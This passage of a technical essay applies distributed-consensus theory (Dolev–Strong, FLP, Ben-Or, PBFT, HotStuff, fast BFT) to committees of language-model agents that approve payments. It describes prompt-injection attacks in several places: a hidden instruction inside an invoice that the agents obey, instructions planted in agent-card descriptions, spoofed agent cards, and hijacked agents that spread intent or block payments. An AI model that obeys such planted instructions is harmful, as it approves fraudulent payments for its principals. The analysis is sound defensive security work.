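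A hijacked agent satisfies all of these conditions. Its key is on the list, nobody has copied the key, and other agents can relay its messages word for word. The theorem allows for this by counting the agent towards f, the limit on faulty agents. In a system without such a limit, a valid signature can make matters worse, because other agents may trust the message more. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that one compromised agent can spread malicious intent through the trust between agents until the whole network is compromised.

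### What A2A and MCP provide

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that agents from different companies use to send one another tasks. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires production systems to encrypt their connections, and it requires an agent that receives a request to authenticate the caller. The caller should also check the receiving server's certificate. The caller's credentials travel in the header of each web request. The software company Red Hat (2025) explains that A2A manages the identity of agents in this transport layer, not inside the messages they exchange.

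If each agent has its own credentials and its own server, A2A provides an authenticated channel. Agent 4 knows that a vote came from agent 2 but can't prove it to agent 5, because both ends of the encrypted connection share the key that protects the traffic, and either could have produced a given record. A committee that uses A2A with no additions is therefore still subject to the one-third limit. The specification also allows several agents to share one address, with a routing label that the server can interpret in any way. The certificate then identifies only the server, and the caller has to trust the server to pass the request to the right agent.

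A2A uses signatures for *agent cards*, which are public files that give an agent's name, skills, address and required credentials. Ghumare (2026) reports in *A2A v1.0* that version 0.3 added a field for signatures in 2025, and that version 1.0 settled how to produce and check them. Before signing, the publisher puts the card into a standard form, with its fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces, so that harmless reformatting does not invalidate the signature. Signing is optional under the A2A Protocol, and clients "should" verify at least one signature before they trust a card.

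A signed card shows who published an agent's description, but not what the agent later wrote. The specification's sample messages contain a role, an identifier and some text, but no signature. Chapman (2026) writes in *End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging*, an experimental draft specification, that existing agent protocols secure the connection and authenticate the caller but provide no evidence that would prevent the other party from later denying what it asserted. Dolev–Strong needs that evidence. Borcherding notes in *Partially Authenticated Algorithms for Byzantine Agreement* that conventional authenticated protocols require nodes to sign every message, a requirement that signed cards do not meet.

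Developers can add the missing signatures themselves. JACS, a software library, signs the results that A2A agents produce and records a chain of custody as those results pass from agent to agent. A committee could handle votes the same way if all its members used the library and checked the signatures.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, such as the ledger where a committee member looks up a supplier. Authorization is optional under the protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the July 2026 revision. If a remote server uses authorization, the agent's program obtains an access token and includes it in every request. A tool that runs as a local program gets its credentials from its environment instead.

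The protocol limits what a stolen or misdirected token can do. Model Context Protocol (2025) already required clients to name the server they wanted a token for. Under the 2026 rules, a server must reject tokens meant for another server and may not pass them on. Model Context Protocol (2026) also forbids clients from reusing their credentials with a different authorization server, the service that issues tokens.

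These are useful precautions against theft, but an access token is not a signature. Anyone who holds it can use it, and it stays the same whatever the request contains. The ledger server could make up a request, attach an agent's token and present it as the agent's, so the record wouldn't convince a third party. The token also stands for permission to act on someone's behalf, so if five agents act for the same finance director, their tokens can all lead back to her.

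### Which key, and why it signed

Engineers can satisfy the conditions of the Dolev–Strong proof that concern keys and messages. They can give each agent its own key, keep the keys in separate processes that don't run a model, and install the same list of public keys everywhere. Ordinary code can put each vote into a fixed format, sign it, relay the originals and count the signatures. None of this depends on how the language model behaves. The signing process can also refuse to sign a second, different vote on the same request, and tamper-resistant hardware can enforce this rule even against the agent's operator.

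A signature doesn't show why an agent voted as it did. If an invoice contains a hidden instruction to approve it and the model obeys, the signing code receives a vote in the right format with the right request number, and signs it. The signed message can be identical to one from an agent that checked the invoice carefully, so inspecting the message won't reveal the difference.

Ghumare, citing the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes two attacks on agent cards that show the limits of what a signature proves. In one, an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so that tasks go to the attacker. A client that checks the signature against the trusted agent's key will detect the change. In the other, the descriptions in a card contain instructions aimed at the model that reads it. If the key's owner publishes such a card, the signature is valid and the instructions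 still reach the model. Ghumare therefore advises clients to verify the signature first and decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind it.

Automation can weaken even the link between a key and its owner's intentions. AG2, a framework for building agents, lets a developer add a function that rewrites an agent's card for individual requests, and the server then signs whatever the function returns. The signature is therefore valid even if someone has tampered with the function to alter the card.

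Chu makes a broader claim, derived within a seven-layer model of agent systems, that a defence in one layer can't detect an attack confined to another. Real attacks may not stay inside one layer, but the claim fits the committee example. The signature check examines the vote, and the attack happened earlier, when the model read the invoice. If seven agents follow the same hidden instruction, the bank receives a payment order with seven valid signatures and has no cryptographic reason to reject it.

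## Timing and the impossibility of agreement under asynchrony

The Dolev–Strong protocol ends each round at a fixed time, so it needs a known limit on how long a message can take. A payment agent, however, might answer in five seconds or spend an hour querying ledgers. If delay has no limit, no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement, even if the only possible fault is one node crashing.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement in an asynchronous network if even one node may stop. Computer scientists call this the FLP theorem, after their initials. It holds even if no node lies, at most one stops, and the network delivers every message intact and exactly once. Messages may, however, take arbitrarily long and arrive out of order. The nodes have no synchronised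 clocks, so they can't use timeouts, and they can't detect that another node has stopped. The theorem applies even to a weak form of agreement, which requires only that at least one node eventually decides in every run, that no two nodes decide differently, and that both "approve" and "refuse" are possible outcomes.

### A run that never ends

In the proof, a scheduler chooses which agent acts next and which message it receives. The scheduler may delay any message but must eventually deliver it. A state of the committee consists of every agent's memory and all messages in transit. A state is undecided if it can still lead to either decision, depending on the scheduler's later choices.

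At least one starting state is undecided. Eleven starting states form a line from ten votes to refuse to ten votes to approve, with one agent's vote changing at each step. By validity, the first state can only end in "refuse" and the last only in "approve". If no state in the line were undecided, a state that always ends in "refuse" would be next to one that always ends in "approve". These two states differ in one vote, say agent 5's. If agent 5 crashes before it sends anything, the other nine behave identically in both cases and reach the same decision, which contradicts the assumption that the two states always end differently.

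The scheduler can also keep the committee undecided. From any undecided state in which a message is waiting for agent 3, the scheduler can deliver that message and reach another undecided state, if it first lets the right other steps happen. If it could not, delivering the message would always settle the outcome. Since both outcomes are still possible, the result would then depend on when the message arrived. There would be two moments, one step apart, where delivery at one would settle on "refuse" and delivery at the other on "approve". Either agent 3 or another agent takes the step between them.

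- *Another agent takes the step, say agent 7.* Agent 7's step and the delivery to agent 3 don't affect each other, so the committee reaches the same state in either order. That state cannot lead only to "refuse" and also only to "approve".
- *Agent 3 takes the step.* Let agent 3 fall silent at the earlier moment. The other nine must decide without it, because it may have crashed. But agent 3 may only be slow. When it resumes, it can receive the waiting message at once, which leads to "refuse", or take the other step first, which leads to "approve". The nine have already decided, so one of these is impossible.

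The scheduler now goes through the agents in turn, delaying each agent's oldest message just long enough to keep the outcome open before delivering it. Every message arrives and no agent crashes, yet no agent ever decides. The possibility of a crash is enough to prevent a decision, because the other nine agents must be able to decide without agent 3.

### What the theorem leaves open

For each protocol, the theorem shows that an endless run exists, but not that it is likely, because the scheduler has to pick the right moment every time. The theorem also doesn't rule out safety, since a protocol can always wait rather than decide wrongly. Fischer and colleagues give a protocol that always finishes if a majority of nodes are working at the start and none of these crashes later. *Consensus as Collapse Policy* (2026), a preprint on how to interpret such results, warns against concluding that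 coordination as such is impossible. Ten agents can still share everything they have found out about an invoice, but they have no guarantee of reaching a joint decision.

The essay *Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem* applies the theorem to coding agents. Each agent chooses when to read its messages, and a tool call that never returns has the same effect as a crash. The essay concludes that more capable models won't remove the limit. This is correct for deterministic protocols, because the proof doesn't depend on how capable the nodes' programs are. The essay is less convincing when it cites agents that keep reversing one another's design choices. In the theorem, a node can never take back a decision, so those agents may just need a rule that makes choices final.

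To get around the theorem, a designer has to change one of its conditions. One option is to add a failure detector, a service that reports which nodes have stopped. *Circumventing the FLP Impossibility Result with Open Atomic Ethernet* (2026) recounts Chandra and Toueg's result that a detector can be enough for agreement even if it makes temporary mistakes. The essay on coding agents suggests checking whether another agent's process is still running, but notes that an agent stuck in an endless tool call would pass this check.

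### Tossing coins

Ben-Or dropped the requirement that nodes be deterministic in *Another Advantage of Free Choice* (1983). His simpler protocol handles crashes, provided that a majority of nodes keep working. For ten agents, three of which may crash, each round goes as follows:

1. Each agent sends its vote to all and waits for seven votes, since the other three may never come.
2. If at least six of the seven match, the agent sends everyone a proposal for that value. Otherwise it sends a blank. It then waits for seven of these messages.
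3. An agent that receives at least four proposals decides that value. An agent that receives one to three adopts the value as its vote for the next round. An agent that receives none tosses a coin for its next vote.

Agents can't propose two different values in the same round, because each value would need six of the ten votes. An agent decides only after seeing at least four proposals. Every other agent misses at most three messages, so it sees at least one of those proposals, adopts the same value and decides it in the next round. If all ten have to toss coins, the chance that the coins match is 1 in 512. The scheduler can't prevent matches forever, so the protocol finishes with probability 1. Ben-Or's short paper contains no proof, but Aguilera and Toueg published one for crash faults in *The correctness proof of Ben-Or's randomized consensus algorithm* (2012).

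Ben-Or's second protocol handles Byzantine faults but needs more than five times as many nodes as faults, so the committee would need sixteen agents to tolerate three faulty ones. Bracha reduced this to the optimal n ≥ 3f + 1, or ten agents, in *Asynchronous byzantine agreement protocols* (1987). His nodes communicate through a broadcast protocol that filters out some of what faulty nodes send, which makes a Byzantine node look to the others much like one that has only crashed.

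Ben-Or warns that the expected number of rounds may grow exponentially with the size of the group. For ten agents this is bearable if ordinary code runs the rounds, since 512 rounds at a tenth of a second each take less than a minute. They could take hours if each round needed a new answer from a language model. Variation in a model's answers is also no substitute for the random coin flips in Ben-Or's protocol, because five agents that lean towards approving and five that lean towards refusing may give the same answers round after round.

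Coin tosses can also lead the agents to approve a payment that most of them voted to refuse, which a company may dislike. If eight agents vote to refuse and two to approve, each agent may happen to receive five refusals and two approvals. Five refusals are too few for a proposal, so all ten agents toss coins, and the payment could go through. Validity permits this because the agents didn't all start with the same vote.

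### Partial synchrony

In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer kept the nodes deterministic and changed the timing assumption. In one version of their model, message delay has a fixed bound that the designer doesn't know. In the other, the designer knows the bound, but it holds only from some unknown moment on. After that moment, it has to hold only long enough for the protocol to finish.

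Their protocols never break agreement, however late the messages are, but they need a period of timely delivery to terminate. Any protocol that is correct in the second version must also preserve agreement through any delay. If two nodes decided differently during a bad period, the network could still become timely afterwards, and the protocol would have broken agreement in a run where agreement was required.

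In the version with signatures, the agents take turns as coordinator. The coordinator collects signed statements from seven agents confirming that they can accept a particular value, then sends the value and the statements to everyone. Agents that receive this message lock the value and send a confirmation, and the coordinator decides once it has seven confirmations. At least four of these come from correct agents, which will not accept a different value while locked. That leaves at most six agents that could, so no later coordinator can collect seven acceptances for another value. If a coordinator fails, the next agent takes over, a step that later protocols call a view change. Once messages arrive on time, all correct agents decide within 4(n + 1) rounds, or 44 for the committee.

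### Why signatures no longer lower the threshold

In a synchronous system, seven agents that sign their votes can tolerate three faults. Under partial synchrony, tolerating three faults requires ten agents, with or without signatures. Dwork and colleagues prove this by splitting the agents into three groups of at most f each, where f is the number of faults to be tolerated.

Assume that some protocol lets nine agents tolerate three faults, and consider three runs:

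- *Agents 7 to 9 are dead.* Agents 1 to 6 are correct and all want to refuse. By validity and termination they decide "refuse" after some finite time, say ten minutes.
- *Agents 1 to 3 are dead.* Agents 4 to 9 are correct and all want to approve, so they decide "approve", say after twelve minutes.
- *Agents 4 to 6 are Byzantine.* Agents 1 to 3 want to refuse and agents 7 to 9 want to approve. Messages between these two outer groups take more than twelve minutes. The middle group behaves towards agents 1 to 3 as it did in the first run, and towards agents 7 to 9 as it did in the second.

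In the third run, agents 1 to 3 receive exactly what they received in the first run, so they refuse. Agents 7 to 9 receive exactly what they received in the second, so they approve. The protocol therefore violates agreement with only three faults.

The middle agents sign contradictory messages with their own keys, so they forge nothing. The outer groups would catch them by comparing the messages they received, but both groups decide before they can compare. A rule that made the outer groups wait for each other would fail in the first run, where agents 7 to 9 are dead and agents 1 to 6 would wait forever. In a synchronous system, the outer groups would know how long to wait.

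With ten agents the attack fails, because a decision can require seven agents, and any two sets of seven out of ten share at least four members, at least one of whom must be correct. The table gives the smallest committee that can reach a joint decision on its members' votes despite three faults.

| Type of fault | Synchronous | Partially synchronous | Asynchronous, deterministic | Asynchronous, with coin tosses |
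|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes only | 4 | 7 | impossible | 7 |
| Byzantine, with signatures | 7 | 10 | impossible | 10 |
| Byzantine, without signatures | 10 | 10 | impossible | 10 |

A population of AI agents often has a fast network and slow members, but the fast network doesn't lower the threshold. *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus* (Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer, 1987) extends the FLP theorem to show that if there is no limit on how slowly one node may run compared with another, a single possible crash rules out deterministic agreement even when messages arrive promptly.

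If such a limit exists but the designer doesn't know it, nine agents still can't tolerate three faults in a vote. Suppose agents 1 to 3 vote to refuse, agents 4 to 6 vote to approve, and agents 7 to 9 haven't started, so the first six must decide without them. Approving is wrong if agents 4 to 6 are faulty and the latecomers are correct and would vote to refuse. Refusing is wrong if agents 1 to 3 are the faulty ones and the latecomers would vote to approve.

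### How long agents take

Ruan, Wang and colleagues timed three models from 2025 in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025). On school arithmetic problems, the fastest model in a round took 1.3 seconds and the slowest took 15.2. On problems from a hard mathematics competition, the figures were 5.8 and 370.6 seconds. The slowest model changed from round to round, so a designer couldn't fix the delay by leaving one model out. On the arithmetic problems, the slowest was DeepSeek-R1 in 50% of rounds, GPT-5-mini in 42% and Gemini in 8%.

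Agents that use tools vary even more in how long they take. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median turn of its coding agent Claude Code, from starting work to stopping, lasts about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, so a bound measured in September would have been out of date by the new year. Some of these turns would have lasted longer, because a turn also ends when the user interrupts or the agent asks a question.

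An outsider can influence these times too. Someone who submits an invoice with 300 pages of attachments gives the agents more to read, and so has some of the scheduler's power to delay them.

Designs for agent groups tend to avoid the impossibility result by assuming partial synchrony. Ruan and colleagues do this and count an agent that reasons endlessly as crashed. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) does it too, but specifies no failure detector, adaptive timeout or view change, and leaves open how termination could be established "rather than postulated".

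### Choosing a timeout

A timeout is a preset time after which a node stops waiting and moves on. *Odontoceti* (2025), a paper on a blockchain protocol, points out that deterministic protocols need timeouts even under partial synchrony, because the network may be asynchronous for a while.

In this example, a committee's coordinator needs votes from seven agents. The agents must check the invoice again on each attempt, and late votes don't count towards the next one. We assume that half of all checks finish within 45 seconds, 95% within five minutes and 99.9% within 45 minutes. The first and last figures are roughly those for Claude Code, and the 95% figure is made up. If the agents' delays are independent, the results are as follows.

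| Timeout | Attempt succeeds if all ten agents work | Attempt succeeds if three agents are silent | Time lost if three coordinators in a row are silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 17% | 0.8% | 2 minutes 15 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 99.9% | 70% | 15 minutes |
| 45 minutes | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 2 hours 15 minutes |

With a 45-second timeout, a healthy committee fails five times out of six and has to run ten new checks each time. With a 45-minute timeout, it almost never abandons working agents, but three crashed agents can hold up a payment for more than two hours. Five minutes looks like the best of the three, although assuming that delays are independent overstates how well it works. A long invoice or a busy provider slows all ten agents at once.

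A timeout that is too short only wastes time and money in a partially synchronous protocol, but it can break agreement in Dolev–Strong, because that protocol treats every late agent as faulty. With a 45-second timeout, five of the ten agents would be late on average. A correct agent's message might reach agent 4 just before the last round ends and agent 5 just after, so that agent 4 approves and agent 5 defaults to "refuse".

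A designer who doesn't know the right timeout can let it grow. Dwork and colleagues make each round slightly longer than the one before, so that the rounds eventually outlast the true delay. Doubling the timeout with each attempt reaches that point faster. A timeout that starts at 45 seconds grows to 48 minutes by the seventh attempt.

The designer can also keep the slow model out of the protocol. Ordinary code can sign and exchange messages within milliseconds, and enter "no opinion" for a model that hasn't finished by the deadline. The timing assumption then covers only the code and the network, so agreement no longer depends on the model's speed. However, the committee may decide without the agents that were checking most thoroughly.

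A business deadline needs similar care. Suppose each agent has the rule "if there is no decision by five o'clock, refuse". Agent 2 may receive a valid certificate for approval at 4:59, while agent 1's copy arrives at 5:01. Agent 1 will then have refused a payment that agent 2 approved. It is safer to make "refuse because time ran out" a proposal that needs seven votes like any other.

### When a provider fails

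If five of the ten agents run on one provider and it goes down, the other five can't assemble seven votes, whatever timeout they use. Letting a majority of the remaining agents decide would be unsafe, because the provider may still be running behind a broken connection. Its five agents may have concluded that the other five are down, and each half could then decide on its own.

Under partial synchrony, an outage that ends counts as a delay, not a fault. Even if all ten agents go offline, the committee only pauses, provided each agent comes back with its record of what it has locked and signed.

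To keep working through an outage, the company can spread the agents over four providers, with three agents on each of two and two on each of the others. Losing any one provider then leaves at least seven agents. If a provider with three agents fails, all seven remaining agents must answer, so until the outage ends a single hijacked agent can block every payment by staying silent.

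## Practical Byzantine fault tolerance and its successors

A company makes thousands of payments, so its agents must agree on a sequence of commands. Every copy of the ledger must apply the same payments in the same order, a task called state machine replication. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, presented what they call the first protocol to do this correctly despite Byzantine faults in an asynchronous network. The protocol is known as PBFT, and many later ones build on it, including several that run blockchains. Like the protocols of Dwork and colleagues, PBFT never breaks agreement, however late messages are, but it makes progress only once delays stop growing.

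### Why two quorums share a correct node

A protocol can't wait for more than n − f nodes, because the other f may never answer. When n = 3f + 1, that makes a quorum of 2f + 1. Two such quorums have 4f + 2 places between them, but there are only 3f + 1 nodes to fill them, so at least f + 1 nodes belong to both:

(2f + 1) + (2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1

Any two quorums share at least f + 1 nodes, and at most f nodes are faulty, so at least one shared node is correct. A correct node never votes for two values in the same step, so two quorums can't back different values. With four nodes, for example, any two quorums of three share at least two nodes, at most one of which is faulty.

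The same calculation shows why 3f nodes are too few. Nine agents with three faulty can wait for only six votes, and two sets of six may share just three agents, all of them faulty. Castro and Liskov (2002), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, explain this with the example of a stored value. One client writes a new value, which is confirmed once n − f nodes have stored it. Another client then reads from n − f nodes. The two sets may have only n − 2f nodes in common, and f of those may be faulty and return the old value. The reader is sure to reach a correct node that has the new value only if n − 3f is at least one.

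Quorums have to grow with the group. Two quorums of 2f + 1 have a minimum overlap of f + 1 only when n is exactly 3f + 1, though *SoK* (2025), a survey of protocols that make decisions final quickly, gives this overlap whenever n is at least 3f + 1. If the company adds an eleventh agent and still accepts seven votes, two quorums may share only three agents. It would need eight votes and would still tolerate only three faults.

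### The protocol with four nodes

Suppose four computers, numbered 0 to 3, each hold a copy of the company's ledger and run the same ordinary program on it. At most one is faulty. One node is the leader, which Castro and Liskov call the primary, and the other three are backups. A *view* is a period with one leader. Node 0 leads view 0, node 1 leads view 1, and so on in rotation. The accounts system is the client, which sends in commands:

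1. *Request.* The client sends node 0 a signed command, "pay invoice 4471", with a timestamp that stops the nodes from executing it twice.
2. *Pre-prepare.* Node 0 gives the command the next free number, say 8. It sends the backups a signed message with the view, the number and a digest of the command, which is a short fingerprint of its text.
3. *Prepare.* A backup accepts this message if the signatures are valid, the view is current, and it hasn't already accepted a different command as number 8 in this view. It then sends a "prepare" message to everyone. A node is *prepared* when it holds the command, the leader's message and matching "prepare" messages from two backups, one of which can be itself.
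4. *Commit.* Each prepared node sends everyone a "commit" message. When a node is prepared and has three matching commits, including its own, it executes the command, provided that it has already executed numbers 1 to 7.
5. *Reply.* Each node sends its result straight to the client, which accepts a result once two nodes have returned it. At least one of those two is correct.

For larger groups, the numbers are 2f matching prepares, 2f + 1 commits and f + 1 replies.

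The pre-prepare message only proposes an order, and a faulty leader can propose different orders to different nodes. It might tell node 1 that number 8 is invoice 4471, and nodes 2 and 3 that it is invoice 4472. The prepare phase prevents both commands from going ahead. A node becomes prepared only if three nodes, counting the leader, back the same command for that number. Two different commands can't both get this support, because any two sets of three nodes share a correct node, and a correct node backs only one command for each number.

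The commit phase protects the order when the leader changes. Suppose the nodes executed each command as soon as it was prepared. Node 3 collects its "prepare" messages for invoice 4471 and pays it as number 8, but the network delays the messages to the other nodes. Nodes 0, 1 and 2 time out and move to view 1. The payment was not prepared at any of them, so node 1, the new leader, finds no record of a decision and gives number 8 to another payment. The ledgers now differ, although no node is faulty.

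With the commit phase, node 3 can't execute the command until three nodes have sent commits. At least two of those nodes are correct and have prepared the command. The new leader must receive messages from three of the four nodes before it can start, so it receives one from at least one of those two and learns about the command.

### Checkpoints and changes of leader

The nodes have to keep their messages as evidence for a later change of leader, but they can't keep them forever. In Castro and Liskov's protocol, each node therefore computes a digest of its whole state at regular intervals, for example every 100 commands, and sends it to the others. Three matching signed digests prove that the state is correct and make it a *stable checkpoint*, so the nodes can discard all earlier messages. A node that has fallen behind can copy the state from another node and check it against the digests.

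A backup starts a timer when it receives a command it has not yet executed. If the timer runs out, the backup stops taking part in the current view and asks for the next one. It sends its latest stable checkpoint, with proof, and the evidence for every later command that was prepared at that node. Node 1 becomes leader once it has such messages from three nodes, including itself. It proposes each prepared command again under its old number and fills any gaps with commands that do nothing. The backups repeat this calculation from the same messages, so a faulty new leader can't drop a payment unnoticed.

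One faulty backup can't keep forcing changes of leader, because at least f + 1 nodes must request each change. A faulty leader can force a change by staying silent, but because the leader role rotates, at most f leaders in a row can be faulty. If a new view also fails, the nodes double their timeout before trying the next one.

Two earlier systems, Rampart and SecureRing, removed suspected nodes from the group. Castro and Liskov point out that an attacker could exploit this by taking over one node, letting it behave normally, and slowing down correct nodes until the others remove them. As the group shrinks, the compromised node's share of it grows until it exceeds the bound on faulty nodes. PBFT never has to remove a node to make progress. A payments committee that expelled slow agents would have the same weakness as Rampart and SecureRing.

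### What replication cost in 1999

Castro and Liskov tested PBFT on four workstations with a replicated version of NFS, a standard system for sharing files over a network. Their benchmark creates directories, copies source code, inspects files and compiles a program, as a programmer would. It took 64.48 seconds on the replicated system, 3% longer than the 62.52 seconds it took on the workstation maker's ordinary NFS.

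That comparison favors PBFT because the ordinary system had to write some changes to disk before it answered, while the replicated one could rely on its other copies to keep the data safe. When Castro and Liskov ran their own file system without replication, the benchmark took 51.07 seconds, so replication added 26% to the running time. A command that did nothing took 3.35 milliseconds with replication and 0.82 without. All these runs had a working leader, and the tested software did not yet include view changes. In the 2002 article, which also adds periodic recovery of nodes, Castro and Liskov report that their replicated system, with four and seven nodes, ran between 2% faster and 24% slower than unreplicated commercial systems.

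Much of the speed came from avoiding signatures. The nodes authenticated most messages with codes computed from a key shared by the sender and receiver. On a computer of the time, producing a signature took 43 milliseconds, while computing a code took about ten microseconds. A code proves who sent a message only to its receiver, so the 1999 version kept signatures for view changes. The 2002 version doesn't need signatures for any of its messages, which is consistent with the result that signatures don't lower the threshold under partial synchrony.

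This overhead is tiny for a committee of language-model agents, because the protocol adds only a few milliseconds to a decision that takes a model 45 seconds.

### Simpler changes of leader

PBFT replaces its leader when the leader appears to have failed, using a separate procedure with its own messages and rules. In *HotStuff*, Yin, Malkhi and colleagues (2018) call such procedures "far from simple" and prone to bugs, and note that Abraham and colleagues found a safety violation in Zyzzyva, a faster relative of PBFT.

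Tendermint, a protocol that several blockchains use, changes its leader, called the proposer, every round and has no separate view change. According to *Fast Tendermint* (Vander Vos and Cason, 2026), the proposer sends a value, and the nodes vote on it twice. A node that sees n − f votes in the first ballot casts its second vote and locks the value. After n − f second votes, the value is final. If a round fails, the next proposer offers the value that most recently won a first ballot. In later rounds, a locked node rejects any other value unless it sees proof that the value won a first ballot no earlier than the one in which the node locked its own.

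But the new proposer may not have information about the latest lock, so Tendermint waits long enough for slow messages to arrive. A protocol is called *responsive* if it can proceed as soon as n − f nodes have answered, without such a delay. PBFT is responsive, but its leader changes require a lot of communication because the new leader has to forward evidence from n − f nodes to every node.

HotStuff combines responsiveness with leader changes that need little communication. Nodes send their votes only to the leader, which merges them into a *threshold signature*. Each node holds part of a key, and any 2f + 1 partial signatures combine into one that anyone can check with a single public key. A certificate therefore contains one signature, however many nodes voted. The table shows how the number of signatures and authentication codes that nodes receive grows with n, according to Yin and colleagues.

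| Protocol | Working leader | One change of leader | f leaders fail in a row | Responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT | n² | n³ | fn³ | yes |
| Tendermint | n² | n² | fn² | no |
| Tendermint with threshold signatures | n | n | fn | no |
| HotStuff | n | n | fn | yes |

PBFT needs 2n(n − 1) messages between n nodes for one command, and HotStuff needs about 8(n − 1). With ten nodes, that is 180 messages for PBFT and about 72 for HotStuff. With a hundred, it is 19,800 and about 792. The difference would hardly matter for ten agents, but it would for a blockchain with hundreds of nodes.

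This requires a third round of voting. Suppose four nodes use only two rounds, and node 3 is faulty. Node 0 locks a value, but the others move on before they hear of it. The next leader hears from nodes 1, 2 and 3 and proposes a different value. Nodes 1 and 2 vote for it, and node 0 refuses. Node 3 withholds its vote until nodes 0 and 2 have given up on this leader. Its late vote gives the leader the three needed for a certificate, but only node 1 receives the certificate in time and locks the new value. The next leader hears from nodes 0, 2 and 3, and the same thing happens again. With well-chosen message delays, this can repeat forever.

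HotStuff prevents this by having a node lock a value only after an extra ballot, which shows that at least f + 1 correct nodes already hold the certificate for it. Any n − f nodes include at least one of them, so the next leader always learns of the value without waiting for the slowest node. Yin and colleagues recover much of the time added by the extra ballot by overlapping the ballots, so that one vote can serve as the first ballot on the newest command, the second on the one before it, and the third on the one before that.

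### Graphs of blocks and faster decisions

With a single leader, every command has to pass through one node, and its network connection can limit the whole group. Some newer protocols spread this work over all the nodes. Each node regularly publishes a block of commands with references to blocks it has received from others, so the blocks form a graph instead of a chain. A reference also serves as a vote. Correct nodes end up with the same graph and apply the same rule to it, so they can derive the same order of commands. *Odontoceti*, a protocol of this type, reduces the number of communication rounds from three to two, but it tolerates fewer than 20% faulty nodes, down from 33%.

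Several designs from 2025 and 2026 make that trade with an ordinary leader, using one round for the proposal and one for a single vote. Fast Tendermint requires n > 5f, or six nodes to tolerate one fault, and a value is final after n − f votes, here five. Suppose one node has seen five votes for invoice 4471 and booked the payment. Any other node that collects five votes will find at least three for the same invoice, because at most one correct node didn't vote for it and at most one faulty node reports a different vote. No other value can have three votes, so three are enough to bind the next leader to that invoice. With four nodes, a node that collects three votes might find only one for the decided value, which is why PBFT needs another round of voting.

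*Optimality and Trade-offs in Fast BFT SMR (Extended Version)* (2026) explains intuitively why 5f nodes are too few for such speed. In a group of ten nodes, two of them faulty, four correct nodes may see command x before y while the other four see y before x. The faulty pair tells one node that x came first, giving it six votes for x, and tells another that y came first, giving it six votes for y. As far as the first node can tell, six correct nodes may have voted for x, and the faulty pair may have brought some other node's count to the eight votes it needs to decide on x. The first node therefore has to respect x. By the same reasoning, the second has to respect y.

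That lower bound of 5f + 1 applies to replication in which nodes report the order in which they saw commands. According to *Minimmit* (Chou, Lewis-Pye and O'Grady, 2025), 5f − 1 nodes are enough when a single leader makes the proposal. Vander Vos and Cason explain that protocols reach this tighter bound by identifying and excluding faulty leaders, but that the added complexity has deterred designers of real systems.

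Chou and colleagues justify the lower tolerance by arguing that when thousands of machines take part, as in modern blockchains, an attack on a large share of them would be very expensive and therefore unlikely. In their simulation of 50 nodes in ten regions of the world, Minimmit took 220 milliseconds to make a block final, compared with 299 for a conventional design with two ballots. Minimmit also lets the next leader start after 2f + 1 votes, before the previous block is final. This cut the total wait for a new transaction to 366 milliseconds, from 410 in another fast design.

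Solana, a large public blockchain, switched to a protocol of this kind, Alpenglow, on 21 October 2026. According to The Block's *Anza's Alpenglow goes live on Solana, cutting finality to 150 milliseconds* (2026), the developer Anza says that transactions now become final in about 150 milliseconds, down from 12.8 seconds. Solana weights each node's vote by the money it has deposited. Crypto Valley Journal's *Solana Alpenglow upgrade to cut finality to 150 milliseconds* (2026) explains that a block is final after one round of voting if 80% of the deposits back it, and needs a slower path if support is between 60% and 80%. That article, published before the launch, noted that Solana itself called the 150 milliseconds an expectation, and that the figure was still unproven on the main network.

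Alpenglow's designers also claimed that it could simultaneously tolerate 20% Byzantine nodes and another 20% crashed nodes. Vander Vos and Cason report that later work refuted this. Chou and colleagues trace the problem to an assumption that faulty leaders can't send different proposals to different nodes. That assumption fails under partial synchrony.

For the payments committee, this is a poor trade. Ten agents could tolerate only one fault under n ≥ 5f + 1, or two under the tighter bound, and would save less than a tenth of a second. The argument from thousands of independent machines doesn't apply to ten agents in one company either. Kudzu, another recent design, is a better compromise. It requires n ≥ 3f + 2p + 1 and needs only one ballot when at most p nodes are faulty. With p = 0, ten agents still tolerate three faults, and they skip the second ballot whenever all ten respond and agree.

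### Why replicas have to be deterministic

Nodes that agree on the order of commands keep their ledgers equal only if the program is deterministic. Castro and Liskov therefore require that all nodes start in the same state and that an operation run in the same state with the same arguments always give the same result.

Even a file system breaks this rule, because it records the time of each change and no two clocks agree exactly. In the replicated NFS, the leader proposes a time with each command. Every node then uses the proposed time or one tick after the latest time already used, whichever is later. Once the nodes have agreed on the proposal, clocks no longer affect the result.

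Suppose the four replicas are language models and the client asks them whether to pay invoice 4471. Node 0 answers "Approve, the invoice matches the order", node 1 answers "Yes, pay it", and node 2 answers "Approved, on the usual 30-day terms". Node 3 is faulty and stays silent. All three correct nodes have approved, but the client needs two identical replies and no two match. Asking again doesn't help, because PBFT nodes store their last reply and resend it. If node 3 can see the other replies, it can instead choose which one the client accepts by copying it word for word. Copying node 2's reply, for example, would make the client accept the 30-day terms.

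The problem gets worse if the nodes also store their answers. Node 2 schedules the payment for next month while the other two pay it at once, so its balance differs from theirs. At the next checkpoint, no three digests match, so the checkpoint never becomes stable. PBFT nodes reject commands numbered too far beyond the last stable checkpoint, so with the settings of the 1999 tests, the service would stop after 256 commands, even if no node was faulty.

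A developer can reduce the variation by setting a model to always choose its most likely next word. Some variation can remain because a provider's servers may round numbers differently from one run to the next. The setting also doesn't help when the replicas run different models, as they should if the designer wants their faults to be independent.

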